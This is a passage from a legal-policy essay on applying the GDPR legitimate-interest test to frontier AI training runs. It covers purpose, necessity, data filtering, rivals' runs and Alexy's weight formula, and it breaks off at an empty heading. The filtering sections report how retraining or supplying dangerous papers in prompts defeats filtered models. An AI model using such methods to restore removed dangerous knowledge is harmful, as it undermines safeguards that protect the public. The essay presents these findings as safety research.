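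The two sides also disagree about the safeguards. The Council refers to Article 21 of the GDPR, on the right to object, and Article 24, on technical and organisational measures. noyb says both apply anyway, so mentioning them adds nothing. This is correct when a company relies on legitimate interest. But KIberblick reports that the Council would apply the right to object to all AI processing regardless of its legal basis, which would extend it to companies that rely on a contract, for example.

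The Council's version looks weaker than the Commission's on the right to object. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right. Article 21 requires people to object on grounds relating to their particular situation, and a company can refuse if it shows compelling reasons that outweigh theirs. If the Council's text only refers to Article 21, a company would have to weigh each objection but would not have to accept it.

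The rules on sensitive data that KIberblick reports largely match the Board's approach. A company must delete any sensitive data it finds or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties.

A less conspicuous part of the Council's mandate, the new Article 25a on pseudonymised data, could matter more. A company pseudonymises data by removing names and other direct identifiers, but someone with additional information could still connect the data to a person. KIberblick explains that such data would not count as personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people concerned. A developer in that position could buy a pseudonymised dataset and train on it without applying the legitimate-interest test.

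The definition of personal data is also a central concern for Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law. He wrote a paper on AI training for the Swedish law firm Lawgent in October 2026. According to Lawgent's summary, *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), Korff welcomes the withdrawal of the Commission's new definition but warns that attempts to revive it continue. He believes adopting it would fundamentally undermine data protection in the EU and violate the Charter.

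Korff also sees no justification for the AI Act's exemption for pre-market testing of general-purpose models. A developer may learn what its model can do only during such testing, so outside scrutiny could be especially useful at that stage.

People who apply data protection law at work have doubts about the reform too. In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector, 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data to develop and operate AI without first obtaining consent (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*). The GDPR already allows this when a company passes the legitimate-interest test, so some respondents may have been objecting to the current law as much as to the proposal.

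### Parliament's turn

The European Parliament has not yet settled its position, and its two lead negotiators disagree sharply. Ströbele Romero quotes the social democrat Marina Kaljurand as saying that there can be no compromises on data protection. Kaljurand does not believe that Europe can become more competitive by hollowing out fundamental rights. The conservative Aura Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda" and thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

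In October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments from other members. Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and only then can it begin negotiating the final text with the Council and the Commission. In March 2026 the EU's heads of government had called for agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of the year, but the data part of the Digital Omnibus will miss that deadline. Until a final text takes effect, AI developers in Europe remain subject to the current Article 6(1)(f).

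## What purpose could justify a frontier training run?

If a law required developers to justify a whole training run, and not only the personal data in it, the purpose step would come first. A developer would have to write down what it hoped to gain before the run began. In data protection law, an interest qualifies under the EDPB's final guidelines only if it is "lawful, clearly articulated and present and effective". The lawfulness requirement would exclude very few training runs. Stating the interest precisely would be harder, because nobody knows in advance everything that people will do with a frontier model.

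### Lawful aims and dangerous abilities

An interest is not legitimate if it is contrary to the law. The EDPB's 2024 opinion mentions the AI Act's ban on manipulative systems and the EU's ban on targeting advertisements at minors. The EDPB's 2026 draft on web scraping adds that scraping must have a lawful purpose, and refers to a joint statement from February 2026 on AI-generated intimate images and defamatory depictions of real people. By analogy, a company could not justify a training run whose purpose was to produce such images or to help customers make nerve gas.

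Few frontier developers, if any, have an unlawful purpose. The purpose step of the test concerns the developer's aim, but the worry about frontier models is mostly about their abilities. A model trained to help chemists may also help a poisoner, even though the developer's aim is lawful. Dangerous abilities would therefore have to count at a later step.

The 2024 opinion also lists violation of intellectual property rights as a factor in whether an interest is lawful. This is an awkward fit, because a developer that trains on pirated books has the same aim as one that pays for them, and only the method is illegal. If an unlawful method could make the interest itself unlawful, the purpose step would take over questions that belong to the rest of the test, as it nearly did in the Dutch decision on Clearview. For training runs, it would be clearer to judge only the aim at this step and leave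 the use of pirated books to copyright law.

### One model, many uses

A frontier developer cannot say exactly what a model is for as easily as the bookshop owner can say what the camera is for, because the same model may draft contracts, write software and answer questions about medicines, and customers find uses the developer never considered. The developer also discovers some abilities only by testing the model after training.

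The EDPB's 2024 opinion accepts that a developer may not know early on how it will deploy a model, but says regulators should still expect "a certain degree of detail" about the context. Examples are the type of model, its expected functions, whether the developer will use it internally or sell it, and whether it is mainly for research or commerce.

The law firm Slaughter and May points out that the opinion did not explain how to state an interest in a general-purpose model whose end use is still undecided. The EDPB addresses this in paragraph 50 of its draft on scraping, where it recommends that the developer refer to the objective of developing the model and indicate in particular whether that objective is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation.

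*EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm REVERA, interprets this to mean that developing a general-purpose model "with no fixed end use yet" can qualify as a legitimate interest. That reading is reasonable, since the Board is unlikely to advise developers on how to describe an interest that could never qualify. But the paragraph only recommends a way to describe the interest, without saying that it is legitimate, and the draft also calls for a case-by-case assessment of every interest.

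The recommendation also requires very little. A developer could follow it by writing "commercial, for outside customers", which is true of nearly every frontier model on sale, so a regulator would learn nothing from it about this particular run.

In its guidance *AI system development*, France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, rejects "the development and improvement of an AI system" as too broad a purpose. The developer of a general-purpose system must name the type of system, such as a large language model or an image generator, and its "technically feasible functionalities and capabilities". In slides presented to EU data protection officers, the CNIL (2024) stresses that the description needs both elements. It therefore also rejects "development of a generative AI model", which leaves out the capabilities, and "development of a model to identify a person's age", which leaves out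 the type.

These French rules concern the purpose of the processing, while the Board's paragraph 50 concerns the interest behind it. A law on training runs would need rules on both, because if a developer could give "having a frontier model" as its interest, any frontier training run would be necessary by definition.

It is not entirely clear how complete the French description has to be. According to the National Law Review, the CNIL says developers who cannot define all future applications may describe the type of system and illustrate its potential key functions. Giving a few examples is much easier than listing every feasible capability, and a developer would naturally choose attractive ones.

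The most useful part of the French guidance for a frontier training run is only recommended as good practice. The CNIL suggests that developers also identify the foreseeable capabilities that carry the most risk and the functions they have excluded by design. A developer following this advice might write that it expects the model to be better than its predecessor at finding software flaws, and that it has excluded help with attacking other people's computers. This would put a dangerous ability on record before training, when a regulator could still ask for a different plan.

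A developer cannot include in its written purpose an ability it did not foresee. Data protection law partly addresses this problem through *purpose limitation*, which bars a company that collects data for one purpose from using them in a way incompatible with that purpose. By analogy, if tests revealed an important ability outside the written purpose, the developer would have to justify the model again before releasing it. The analogy is imperfect because a company can decide not to use an address for marketing, but a model keeps its new ability even if the developer never uses it, and anyone who stole the model would have that ability too. The developer would therefore also need to test the model during the run and compare the results with the written purpose.

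### When does a hoped-for benefit become real?

An interest must also be real and present, not speculative. Revenue from better products easily meets this requirement, because a company with paying customers has a present interest in keeping them. The company does not have to prove that the new product will sell. The Court of Justice accepted in *KNLTB* that a purely commercial interest can qualify.

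Scientific and medical progress is a harder case. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. Few other benefits would weigh as much in favour of training, but Amodei was making a forecast about systems that did not yet exist.

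The case law does not settle how much evidence such a forecast needs. In the Romanian camera case, the interest was protection against a danger, and past thefts showed that the danger was real. When a company seeks a gain, as with marketing, the Court has not asked for proof that the gain will come. A developer could argue that its wish to cure diseases is real today, even if the cures are uncertain. If that were enough, the criterion would exclude only insincere purposes.

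The mathematical proofs of 2026 suggest a more useful standard. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The company's AI model Claude had helped to find it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day after several independent checks, according to their report *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In September OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

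A developer that said in 2020 that it was training a language model to prove the Riemann hypothesis would have been stating a hope. A developer that gives mathematical discovery as its purpose in December 2026 can point to results that earlier models helped to produce and that anyone with the right software can check. The benefit of the next model is still uncertain, but the developer now has evidence for expecting it, just as the bookseller has reason to expect a third broken window after the first two.

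The proofs support a much narrower claim than one about science in general. A computer can check a proof quickly, but a promising drug has to go through trials in patients, and many fail. A developer that named medicine as its purpose would need evidence from medicine, such as a drug candidate found by a model and doing well in trials. The proofs also came from existing models, whereas the purpose of a new run has to be something the next model would add.

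A regulator that accepted a mere hope at the purpose step would have to examine it again at the necessity step. According to the EDPB's opinion, that step begins with the question of whether the processing will allow the company to pursue its purpose at all. For a training run, answering that question would require some reason to think that a model of this kind could deliver the benefit.

### Safety research and national security

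Some developers say they need frontier models to make AI safe. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that many of the most serious problems may arise only in very capable systems and are hard to study without access to one. OpenAI said in its *Charter* (2018) that it has to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to deal effectively with AI's effects on society.

Safety research is a lawful purpose, and a developer can state it precisely, for example by naming a monitoring method that works on its current model and needs testing on a more capable one. It is less clear that the interest is independent of the run. If no comparable model exists, the developer would be creating a danger in order to study it. The interest is easier to accept if rivals already have such models, because the danger then exists with or without the run. Whether a rival's conduct makes the run necessary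 is a question for the next step of the test.

Safety research would also justify less than developers might want, because researchers can study a model inside the company, under tight security and without customers. In *Huber*, the German authorities could keep their register for one use but not for others. By the same logic, a training run justified only by safety research would not entitle the developer to sell the model. A developer that also planned to sell it would have to defend the sale separately, as a commercial purpose.

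National security raises the question of whose interest it is. *OpenAI's approach to AI and national security* (2024) argued that democracies should continue to lead the development of AI. In *Meta*, crime-fighting failed as an interest because it was unrelated to Meta's business. A developer with a defence contract has a closer connection to national security, and it can also rely on the interests of the state as a third party. A developer that said it was training a model to protect the country, without a contract or a request from a government, would be in much the same position as Meta.

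Precision is a problem here too. A ministry may not want the public to know what it needs the model for, so the developer might say only "national security", which could cover anything from translating documents to attacking a power grid. To keep this from being the easiest purpose to claim and the hardest to check, a law on training runs could let the developer give the details to a regulator in confidence and require the ministry to confirm them.

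### Does the step filter anything?

A competent lawyer could get all four purposes through the purpose step. Experience with data protection law supports this, since most of the companies in McIntyre's digest of regulators' decisions failed at the balancing step, according to PPC Land. One could object that if nearly every lawful aim passes, the purpose step is a formality, and a law on training runs should skip it and go straight to the risks.

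A legitimate interest is not enough on its own, because the other two conditions must also be met. Some commentators concluded after *KNLTB* that companies may now use people's data without consent solely for commercial interests, which EU Law Analysis (2024) called "a total misunderstanding". Legitimate interests can also differ in weight. Wery reports that the Board's final guidelines recognise commercial interests more clearly than the draft did, but let their weight vary with their nature and context.

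The better reply to the objection is that the written purpose fixes the standard for the later steps. One cannot tell what counts as a less intrusive alternative until the purpose is known. Suppose a developer wants to train a model for the sake of science. It could word this purpose in either of two ways:

- *Broad*: to advance science by developing the most capable general-purpose model possible.
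- *Narrow*: to help research mathematicians find proofs that a computer can check, and to sell this service to universities.

Under the broad wording, no smaller model could be an adequate alternative, because it would by definition not be the most capable one. The narrow wording lets a regulator ask whether an existing model with better software around it would serve mathematicians as well, or whether the developer could train a smaller model on mathematics and computer code and leave out texts on dangerous viruses. The developer might have a good answer, for example that broad training makes a model better at mathematics, but it would have to support that answer with evidence, which the broad wording would not require.

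The wording also affects the balance. With the broad purpose, the developer can count as a benefit every discovery that a very capable model might make, including cures for diseases that no model has yet helped to cure. The narrow purpose offers a smaller benefit, but a regulator can check it by asking mathematicians. The CNIL already gives a precisely defined interest more weight for this reason. Still, if the run carried even a small risk of a catastrophe, better service for mathematicians would probably not outweigh it, so developers would have a strong incentive to word their purposes broadly. A law that borrowed the test would therefore need a minimum standard of precision at least as strict as the French one. The broad wording would fail that standard because it does not say what the model should be able to do.

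A developer could also respond with a list of forty narrow purposes. Under data protection law, each purpose would have to pass the test separately, and a company can often stop using data for one that fails and continue with the rest. A training run is harder to divide, because the same model would serve all forty purposes and would be just as dangerous if only one were genuine. Perhaps no single purpose would justify the run but all of them together would. A regulator would then have to let the developer add up the benefits, but only after excluding every purpose that an existing or less dangerous model could serve.

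## When would a training run be necessary?

At the necessity step, a developer would have to compare its planned training run with less harmful ways of achieving its documented purpose. It could keep using an existing model, train a smaller or narrower one, remove dangerous material from the training data, or wait for better safeguards. Most of these alternatives would be at least slightly worse than the full run in some way, so the outcome depends largely on how much worse an alternative must be before the developer can reject it.

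### How good does the alternative have to be?

The stricter answer in European data protection law comes from Poiares Maduro, the Advocate General in *Huber*, who considered processing unnecessary if an alternative would "perform adequately". In the passage that the EDPB quotes in its 2024 opinion, he applied this test to the German register. If officials could establish someone's residence status from the local registers, they had to use those, even if a central register was more convenient.

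In *Heinz Huber v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2008), the European Court of Justice did not adopt this standard and let greater effectiveness count in the register's favour. According to the case note *Huber v Bundesrepublik Deutschland (European Citizenship)*, the court did not refer to Maduro's definition of necessity. It rejected the register's use for statistics because anonymous information would fully serve that purpose.

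The European Court of Justice usually asks whether milder means could reasonably work "just as effectively", a test it repeated in *KNLTB*. The EDPB also uses these words in its main text, so they are the better statement of current law. This test is easier for companies to meet than the Court's other phrase, "strictly necessary", suggests. Read literally, it means that a milder method that is 95% as effective is not an alternative. The word "reasonably" may allow for some loss of effectiveness, but the Court has not said how much.

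Neither standard transfers easily to a training run. Maduro was writing about an office that has to establish a person's status, a task with a clear end point, so one can tell whether a method is adequate. A developer that wants the most capable model possible has no such end point. "Adequate" would mean something only if the developer's written purpose named a level of performance, such as the share of a set of test problems that a service for mathematicians must solve.

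The phrase "just as effectively" creates the opposite problem. If the full run would produce even a slightly more capable model than the alternatives, a developer could reject any safeguard that reduces capability.

### Existing models and narrower ones

The least harmful alternative is usually to train no new model. A developer can often get more out of a model it already has by giving it better software, access to documents, or more computing power when it runs. OpenAI succeeded on the fluid-flow problem with thousands of agents, so a developer whose purpose is mathematics would have to explain why using more agents would not be enough.

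An existing model can also use information that it never learned in training if the prompt supplies it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept dangerous biology out of several models' training data, then gave the models an "open-book" test in which each question came with a passage containing the answer. The models did well, which is bad news for safety but also means that a developer cannot justify a new run merely by pointing out that its current model lacks certain facts.

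Narrow models can beat larger general ones at a precisely defined task. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) needed to pick out medical words and phrases in text. They first tried a general-purpose language model with 395 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which scored 0.81 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. A pair of models they trained for the task, totaling 122 million parameters, scored 0.88.

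The task is modest, and neither system is close to a frontier model. The result does not show that narrow models could replace a frontier model for open-ended work such as planning research. But if a developer's written purpose is a list of well-defined services, a regulator could reasonably ask the developer to try narrow models for each one.

Narrow models are not always safer, either. A model trained on genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text can be dangerous because of what it specialises in. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of the genetic model Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes humans, animals and plants) out of its training data. The developers of the protein model ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. A regulator comparing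 a frontier run with a narrow model would have to look at the particular narrow model.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer can also train a model of the planned size but leave out text that would mainly teach it something dangerous. This alternative has the best experimental evidence.

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They searched every document for terms from a list they had compiled from 24,453 papers on risky biology. About 92% of the documents in the main phase of training contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. The strict version of the filter discarded every document with two or more. A milder version did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it passed such documents to a small classifier and discarded only those classified as being about the unwanted topics.

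The team tested the models with questions on subjects such as dual-use virology. The answers are fairly harmless but related to what someone making a biological weapon would need to know. The team also had to remove questions that a model could answer by guessing, without knowing any biology. On the original test, always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%.

| Filter | Risky biology (average score) | General knowledge and reasoning (average score) |
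|---|---|---|
| None | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| Strict | 29.90% | 55.53% |
| Milder in the final phase | 30.38% | 57.88% |

Guessing would give about 25% on the biology questions, so the strict filter removed roughly two-thirds of what the unfiltered model knew beyond chance. It also lowered general ability by about half a point. With the milder filter, general ability was higher than with no filter, but nearly all of that increase came from one test, in which the model has to predict the last word of a passage, so it may be partly luck. In the versions the team measured, filtering added at most 0.83% to the computing power needed for training.

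On these figures, filtering could meet even the demanding "just as effectively" standard, provided the developer's purpose was unrelated to the biology being filtered out. A vaccine developer, however, might need the papers that the filter discards.

Filtering also holds up better than safeguards that developers add after training. O'Brien and colleagues tried to undo it by training the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best later safeguards. The team concedes that 300 million tokens is not very much training in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can do a little can probably do more. They think finding good text may be the harder part, since the dataset and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make.

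The open-book result shows that the filter does not help much if an attacker can find a dangerous paper and give it to the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that a further safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of such material, blocked this attack, but nothing they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. Companies that keep control of their models could make use of the same weakness by training a filtered model and letting only trusted users connect it to a database of sensitive papers. This would answer some of the vaccine developer's objection.

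### Does filtering still work in larger models?

A frontier developer could object that 6.9 billion parameters is small, and that O'Brien and colleagues' models were not competitive with others of their size. Rathi and Radford studied the effect of scale directly by training a series of models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They also filtered more finely, removing individual medical tokens rather than whole documents.

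The effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When the filter removed whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did little better than guessing. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably fall, though the finer filter slightly reduced their knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

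This is encouraging, but the largest of these models was smaller than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*, so the trend would have to continue a long way to reach the frontier. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models need less retraining, as a proportion of their original training compute, to recover the missing knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models require more extensive filtering because they learn more from each example. It is also unclear whether a model could work out dangerous information from harmless data. If it could, filtering would make the run look safer than it was.

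How well filtering training data works also depends on the type of danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence, finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and warns that filtering very large datasets is expensive and prone to error. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the important distinction is between knowledge, which comes from relatively few documents, and tendencies such as producing abusive text. In computer security, defenders and attackers use much the same skills, so filtering out hacking might also remove the ability to find and repair flaws.

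*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method intended to reduce this loss. It confines unwanted knowledge to certain parameters during training, and the developer can erase these afterwards. In a test that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method preserved more of the model's other knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of biology.

Filtering is already ordinary practice, so a developer could not dismiss all of this as laboratory work. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer removed duplicates, sensitive personal data and sexual content from the training data but left filters tailored to individual harms for the future. At the necessity step, a regulator could ask why such a developer did not build those filters before the run.

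### Waiting for better safeguards

Waiting is an alternative only if something is likely to improve in the meantime. A developer that planned a run in August 2025, when *Deep Ignorance* appeared, could have used a filter that removes whole documents. Six months later, it could have used Rathi and Radford's finer method, which had a much stronger effect in small models. The delay would have brought a specific improvement, although nobody could have guaranteed it beforehand.

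If a regulator could always object that next year's safeguards will be better, no run would ever be necessary. Data protection law suggests a limit to this objection, because the EDPB considers alternatives that "may reasonably be available". By analogy, a developer would have to wait for a filter that its engineers expect to finish by March, but not for a general solution to controlling AI. The regulator would have to name the safeguard and give some reason to expect it soon.

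The public also loses out from waiting if the model would have done good in those months. For a company, the larger loss may be that a competitor releases a model first.

### Four plans and three answers

An invented example shows how much depends on the legal standard. A developer is considering four plans, each scored in arbitrary units for the capability it would add and for its expected harm, which combines the likelihood of possible harms with their severity.

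| Plan | Capability gain | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| A: the full run now | 100 | 10 |
| B: the same run with filtered data | 97 | 6 |
| C: plan B after a three-month wait | 90 | 4 |
| D: several narrow models | 55 | 1 |

The regulator first rules out every plan that achieves too little, then chooses the least harmful of those that remain. If an alternative must match A exactly, no other plan qualifies and A is necessary. If the regulator allows a loss of five points, B qualifies and A is no longer necessary. If a gain of 50 is adequate for the purpose, all four plans qualify and the developer may carry out only D. The regulator chooses C if the required gain is above 55 but no more than 90.

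So the same facts can justify the most dangerous plan or the safest one, depending on the standard. The exact-match standard makes the necessity step nearly useless, because a developer could defend four units of harm for the sake of three points of capability. Under Maduro's standard, the result depends on how ambitious a purpose the developer wrote down, so a developer that expected a regulator to apply it would write that it needed a gain of 100.

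A small fixed allowance, such as five points, seems the most workable of these, though it would not settle every dispute. If the filter lowered B's score by six points instead of three, B would score 94 and the full run would count as necessary. Real measurements may not be precise enough to tell these cases apart. In *Deep Ignorance*, the average general score differed by more than two points between the two filters in the table above, which is almost as much as B loses here. The developer should therefore have to name its tests before it knows the results. Otherwise, it could choose the ones on which filtering appears to lower scores the most.

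A larger allowance would turn the necessity step into a balancing exercise. Moving from A to B gives up less than one point of capability for each unit of harm avoided. Moving from B to C gives up 3.5 points per unit, and from C to D almost 12. A regulator that insisted on D would be deciding that the added safety is worth that loss of capability. The Court in *SCHUFA* similarly found that it could not separate necessity from balancing when it considered how long a credit agency may keep data. Using the necessity step only for improvements that sacrifice almost no capability, and leaving the rest to the balancing step, would be clearer. In the example, that would leave the developer with B, and it would still have to justify six units of harm.

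### If a rival would train the model anyway

A developer that prefers plan A may argue that filtering or waiting would achieve nothing, because a competitor will train the full model anyway. This is an argument about *marginal risk*, the harm a model adds beyond what would have happened without it.

The argument can be correct. If a rival will certainly release an equally dangerous model next month, and all the harm comes from criminals who need only one such model, then the developer's own run adds very little harm.

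The result is different if the danger arises separately at each company. Suppose two companies each have an independent 10% chance of having their model stolen. The chance of at least one theft is then 19%, so the second company adds nine percentage points, almost as much as the first. A rival's training run is therefore a much better excuse when the public can already use a similar model elsewhere than when the danger is that the model will be stolen or escape its developer's control.

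A developer that argues a rival's model would help criminals just as much as its own has to apply the same reasoning to the benefits. The rival's model would presumably help scientists just as much too, so the developer's own run would add little for them. The rival's model also becomes one of the alternatives at the necessity step, so a developer whose stated purpose is to help mathematicians would have to explain why they could not use it. A company that wants the revenue for itself avoids this difficulty, but it would then have only its commercial interest to count at the balancing step.

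Every company can also make this argument at the same time. If two companies both plan the full run, each can correctly say that the other is going ahead and that its own run will make almost no difference. If a regulator accepts this from both, the public bears ten units of harm that neither company had to justify and that the regulator could have prevented by refusing both. A regulator with power over both companies should therefore ignore what each says about the other and assess the two runs together.

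The argument is stronger when the rival is beyond the regulator's reach, for example in another country, because refusing the domestic run would not stop the foreign one. But the developer should have to prove its prediction about the rival. Under the GDPR an interest must not be hypothetical, and by analogy a rival's run should not be either. The regulator could ask for evidence that the rival has the computing power, plans a comparable model and will finish at about the same time. If the rival is two years behind, the domestic run brings the danger forward by two years and may also push the rival to hurry.

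European courts have accepted a related argument about data. The Cologne judges gave weight to the fact that search engines could already find the posts Meta wanted to use. The judges could check this at the time, but a company that says a rival will carry out a training run is making a forecast that it gains from making.

### Marginal risk in developers' own policies

Many developers have published policies on when a model would be too dangerous to release or develop further. METR, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, compares twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), using the versions available that December. Eight, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, set conditions for halting development, but Amazon's and xAI's did not. The conditions generally apply when a dangerous ability appears before the developer has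 adequate safeguards. They do not require the developer to show that it needed the model.

Several policies measure how much danger a model adds to a baseline, and the choice of baseline largely determines how far a developer can cite rivals' models to justify its own. OpenAI considered whether a model gives novices meaningful help towards a biological or chemical threat compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compared the expected harm with that in a world without generative AI. Neither baseline includes competitors' recent models, so a developer cannot use them as an excuse. Meta considered how far its AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. This test gives a developer more room to cite rivals, because one could argue that a model does not uniquely enable an attack that a rival's model also makes possible.

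If the baseline moves with the market, a series of models can each pass the test while their combined danger grows large. Suppose that five models appear one after another, each two units more dangerous than the last, and that the limit is three units of added danger. If each developer compares its model with the previous one, all five pass, and the danger reaches ten units. If they all use the situation before the first model as the baseline, the second model fails. But a fixed baseline may also stop a developer from releasing a model that would change nothing. For a regulator responsible for the whole industry, the accumulated danger seems the more serious problem.

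Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2025) said that the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding only a small amount to the risk. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) allowed a similar adjustment if OpenAI confirmed that the rival's system existed, announced the change publicly, judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and kept its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

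The last of these conditions helps prevent a race to the bottom, since two companies that both followed it could not each lower its standards to the other's level. But OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met the conditions, and METR found that all twelve developers planned to revise their policies over time.

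## How could capability gains be weighed against harms?

A developer that passes the necessity step with plan B, the full run with filtered data, still has to justify the harm that filtering does not remove. The example scored gain and harm in arbitrary units, but a real regulator would have to compare mathematical proofs, new medicines and company profits with stolen money, broken encryption or deaths.

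The EDPB gives regulators no method for such comparisons. Legal theory and economics each offer one, but the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same training run.

### Alexy's weight formula

In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy (2003) separates the judgments that go into balancing to try to show that it can be rational. He starts from the Law of Balancing: the more a decision harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one.

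For example, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that having to print health warnings on tobacco interferes only slightly with producers' freedom to pursue their profession, whereas the health risks of smoking are great. The warnings were therefore clearly justified. A total ban would be a serious interference and would need correspondingly strong reasons. Alexy grades each side as light, moderate or serious, and assigns these grades the values 1, 2 and 4.

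The full formula has two more ingredients. *Abstract weight* is the importance of a principle apart from any particular case; the right to life, for instance, ranks above the general freedom to do as one likes. *Reliability* is the quality of the evidence, which scores 1 if it is reliable, ½ if it is plausible and ¼ if it is merely not evidently false. With I for the intensity of the interference, A for abstract weight and R for reliability, the formula is:

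W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

For a training run, side 1 is the gain people lose if a regulator forbids the run, and side 2 is the harm they suffer if the regulator allows it. The run may go ahead if W is above 1, meaning the gain outweighs the harm, and the regulator should forbid it if W is below 1.

Alexy uses the numbers to illustrate judgments that a court has to make and defend in words. He does not think anyone can measure rights this precisely.

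### Plan B on Alexy's scale

A regulator might think that forbidding plan B would delay useful but not vital services. It might grade this loss as moderate (I₁ = 2) and certain (R₁ = 1), and the possible harm as serious (I₂ = 4). If it also gives both sides the same abstract weight, those weights cancel out and it only has to grade the evidence of harm.

| Evidence of harm | R₂ | W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
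| Reliable | 1 | 2 / (4 × 1) = 0.5 | The run is barred |
| Plausible | ½ | 2 / (4 × ½) = 1 | A tie |
| Not evidently false | ¼ | 2 / (4 × ¼) = 2 | The run goes ahead |

The model and its possible victims are the same in every row, so the result depends on the grade for the evidence. A developer that wants permission therefore has a reason to skip further tests that might turn a plausible danger into a reliably proven one. A regulator could counter this by grading missing evidence against whoever could have gathered it. The regulator would then assign R₂ = 1 to a danger if the developer skipped the standard test for it.

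Setting R₁ = 1 is also generous to the developer. A ban would certainly take away its freedom to do the run, but nobody can be certain that the model would have delivered the promised benefits. If the regulator grades those benefits as merely plausible, every value of W in the table halves, and the developer can at best tie. The same happens if the regulator gives human life twice the abstract weight of the freedom to run a business. *Abstract Weight Revisited*, by the legal theorist Víctor García-Yzaguirre, describes abstract weight as a priority between principles that holds however intense the interference is in a particular case, but that other considerations can defeat.

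Reliability is also different from probability. An engineer may have reliable evidence that a dam will fail only once in 10,000 years. The formula has no separate variable for that probability. A regulator could lower I₂ or R₂ to account for it, but with only three grades it could not distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from a risk of one in a million.

### Who wins a tie?

The tie in the table matches a real case, in which the German Constitutional Court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis. The court rated the legislature's claim that the ban was necessary as only "maintainable", which Alexy grades as ½, while the ban's interference with people's liberty was certain. Alexy calculates that, even if the danger to public health was serious, the ban could survive only if this interference was no more than moderate. A moderate interference gives the same figures as plan B, 2 against 4 × ½.

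Under the usual definition in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, a measure is disproportionate only if the interference outweighs the aim, so a tie leaves a ban in place. Under the legitimate-interest test, however, the company wins a tie. If W is 1, the developer of plan B wins when the legal test is whether the affected people's interests override its own, but loses when the test is whether the regulator's ban is excessive.

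A law that used the formula would need a rule for ties, which would be common on such a coarse scale. Three of the nine combinations of light, moderate and serious are ties before anyone grades the evidence. For frontier runs, there is a good reason to let the ban stand in a tie, because a developer can usually carry out a postponed run later but nobody can undo a pandemic. That reason is weaker if the model would have saved lives during the delay.

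### Harm beyond the top of the scale

An accident that kills 100 people and a pandemic that kills 10 million both score 4, the scale's highest grade. A regulator using the scale would therefore have to accept the same moderate benefit as a reason for running either risk, provided the evidence was equally good.

Alexy's finer scale divides each grade into three again, giving nine steps from 1 to 256, each twice the one before. The values double because, in Alexy's view, interference with a right becomes harder to justify at an increasing rate as it grows more severe. For example, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street would be an interference graded 256, weighed against a benefit graded 1.

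This helps only partly, because the scores understate large differences in the number of deaths. A regulator might grade an accident that kills 100 people as the mildest kind of serious harm, which scores 64, and a pandemic that kills 10 million as the worst kind, which scores 256. The pandemic then counts four times as much as the accident, although it kills 100,000 times as many people. If the evidence for the pandemic is only "not evidently false", its score falls to 256 × ¼ = 64, the same as for 100 certain deaths.

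Alexy thinks we could not understand a scale whose grades were divided a third time, and asks what "seriously slightly moderate" could mean. Alexy also believes that hardly any reason can justify the worst violations, so balancing itself can lead to firm limits. A regulator that took this view of a pandemic would hardly weigh capability gains against it.

### Expected value and its unknown probabilities

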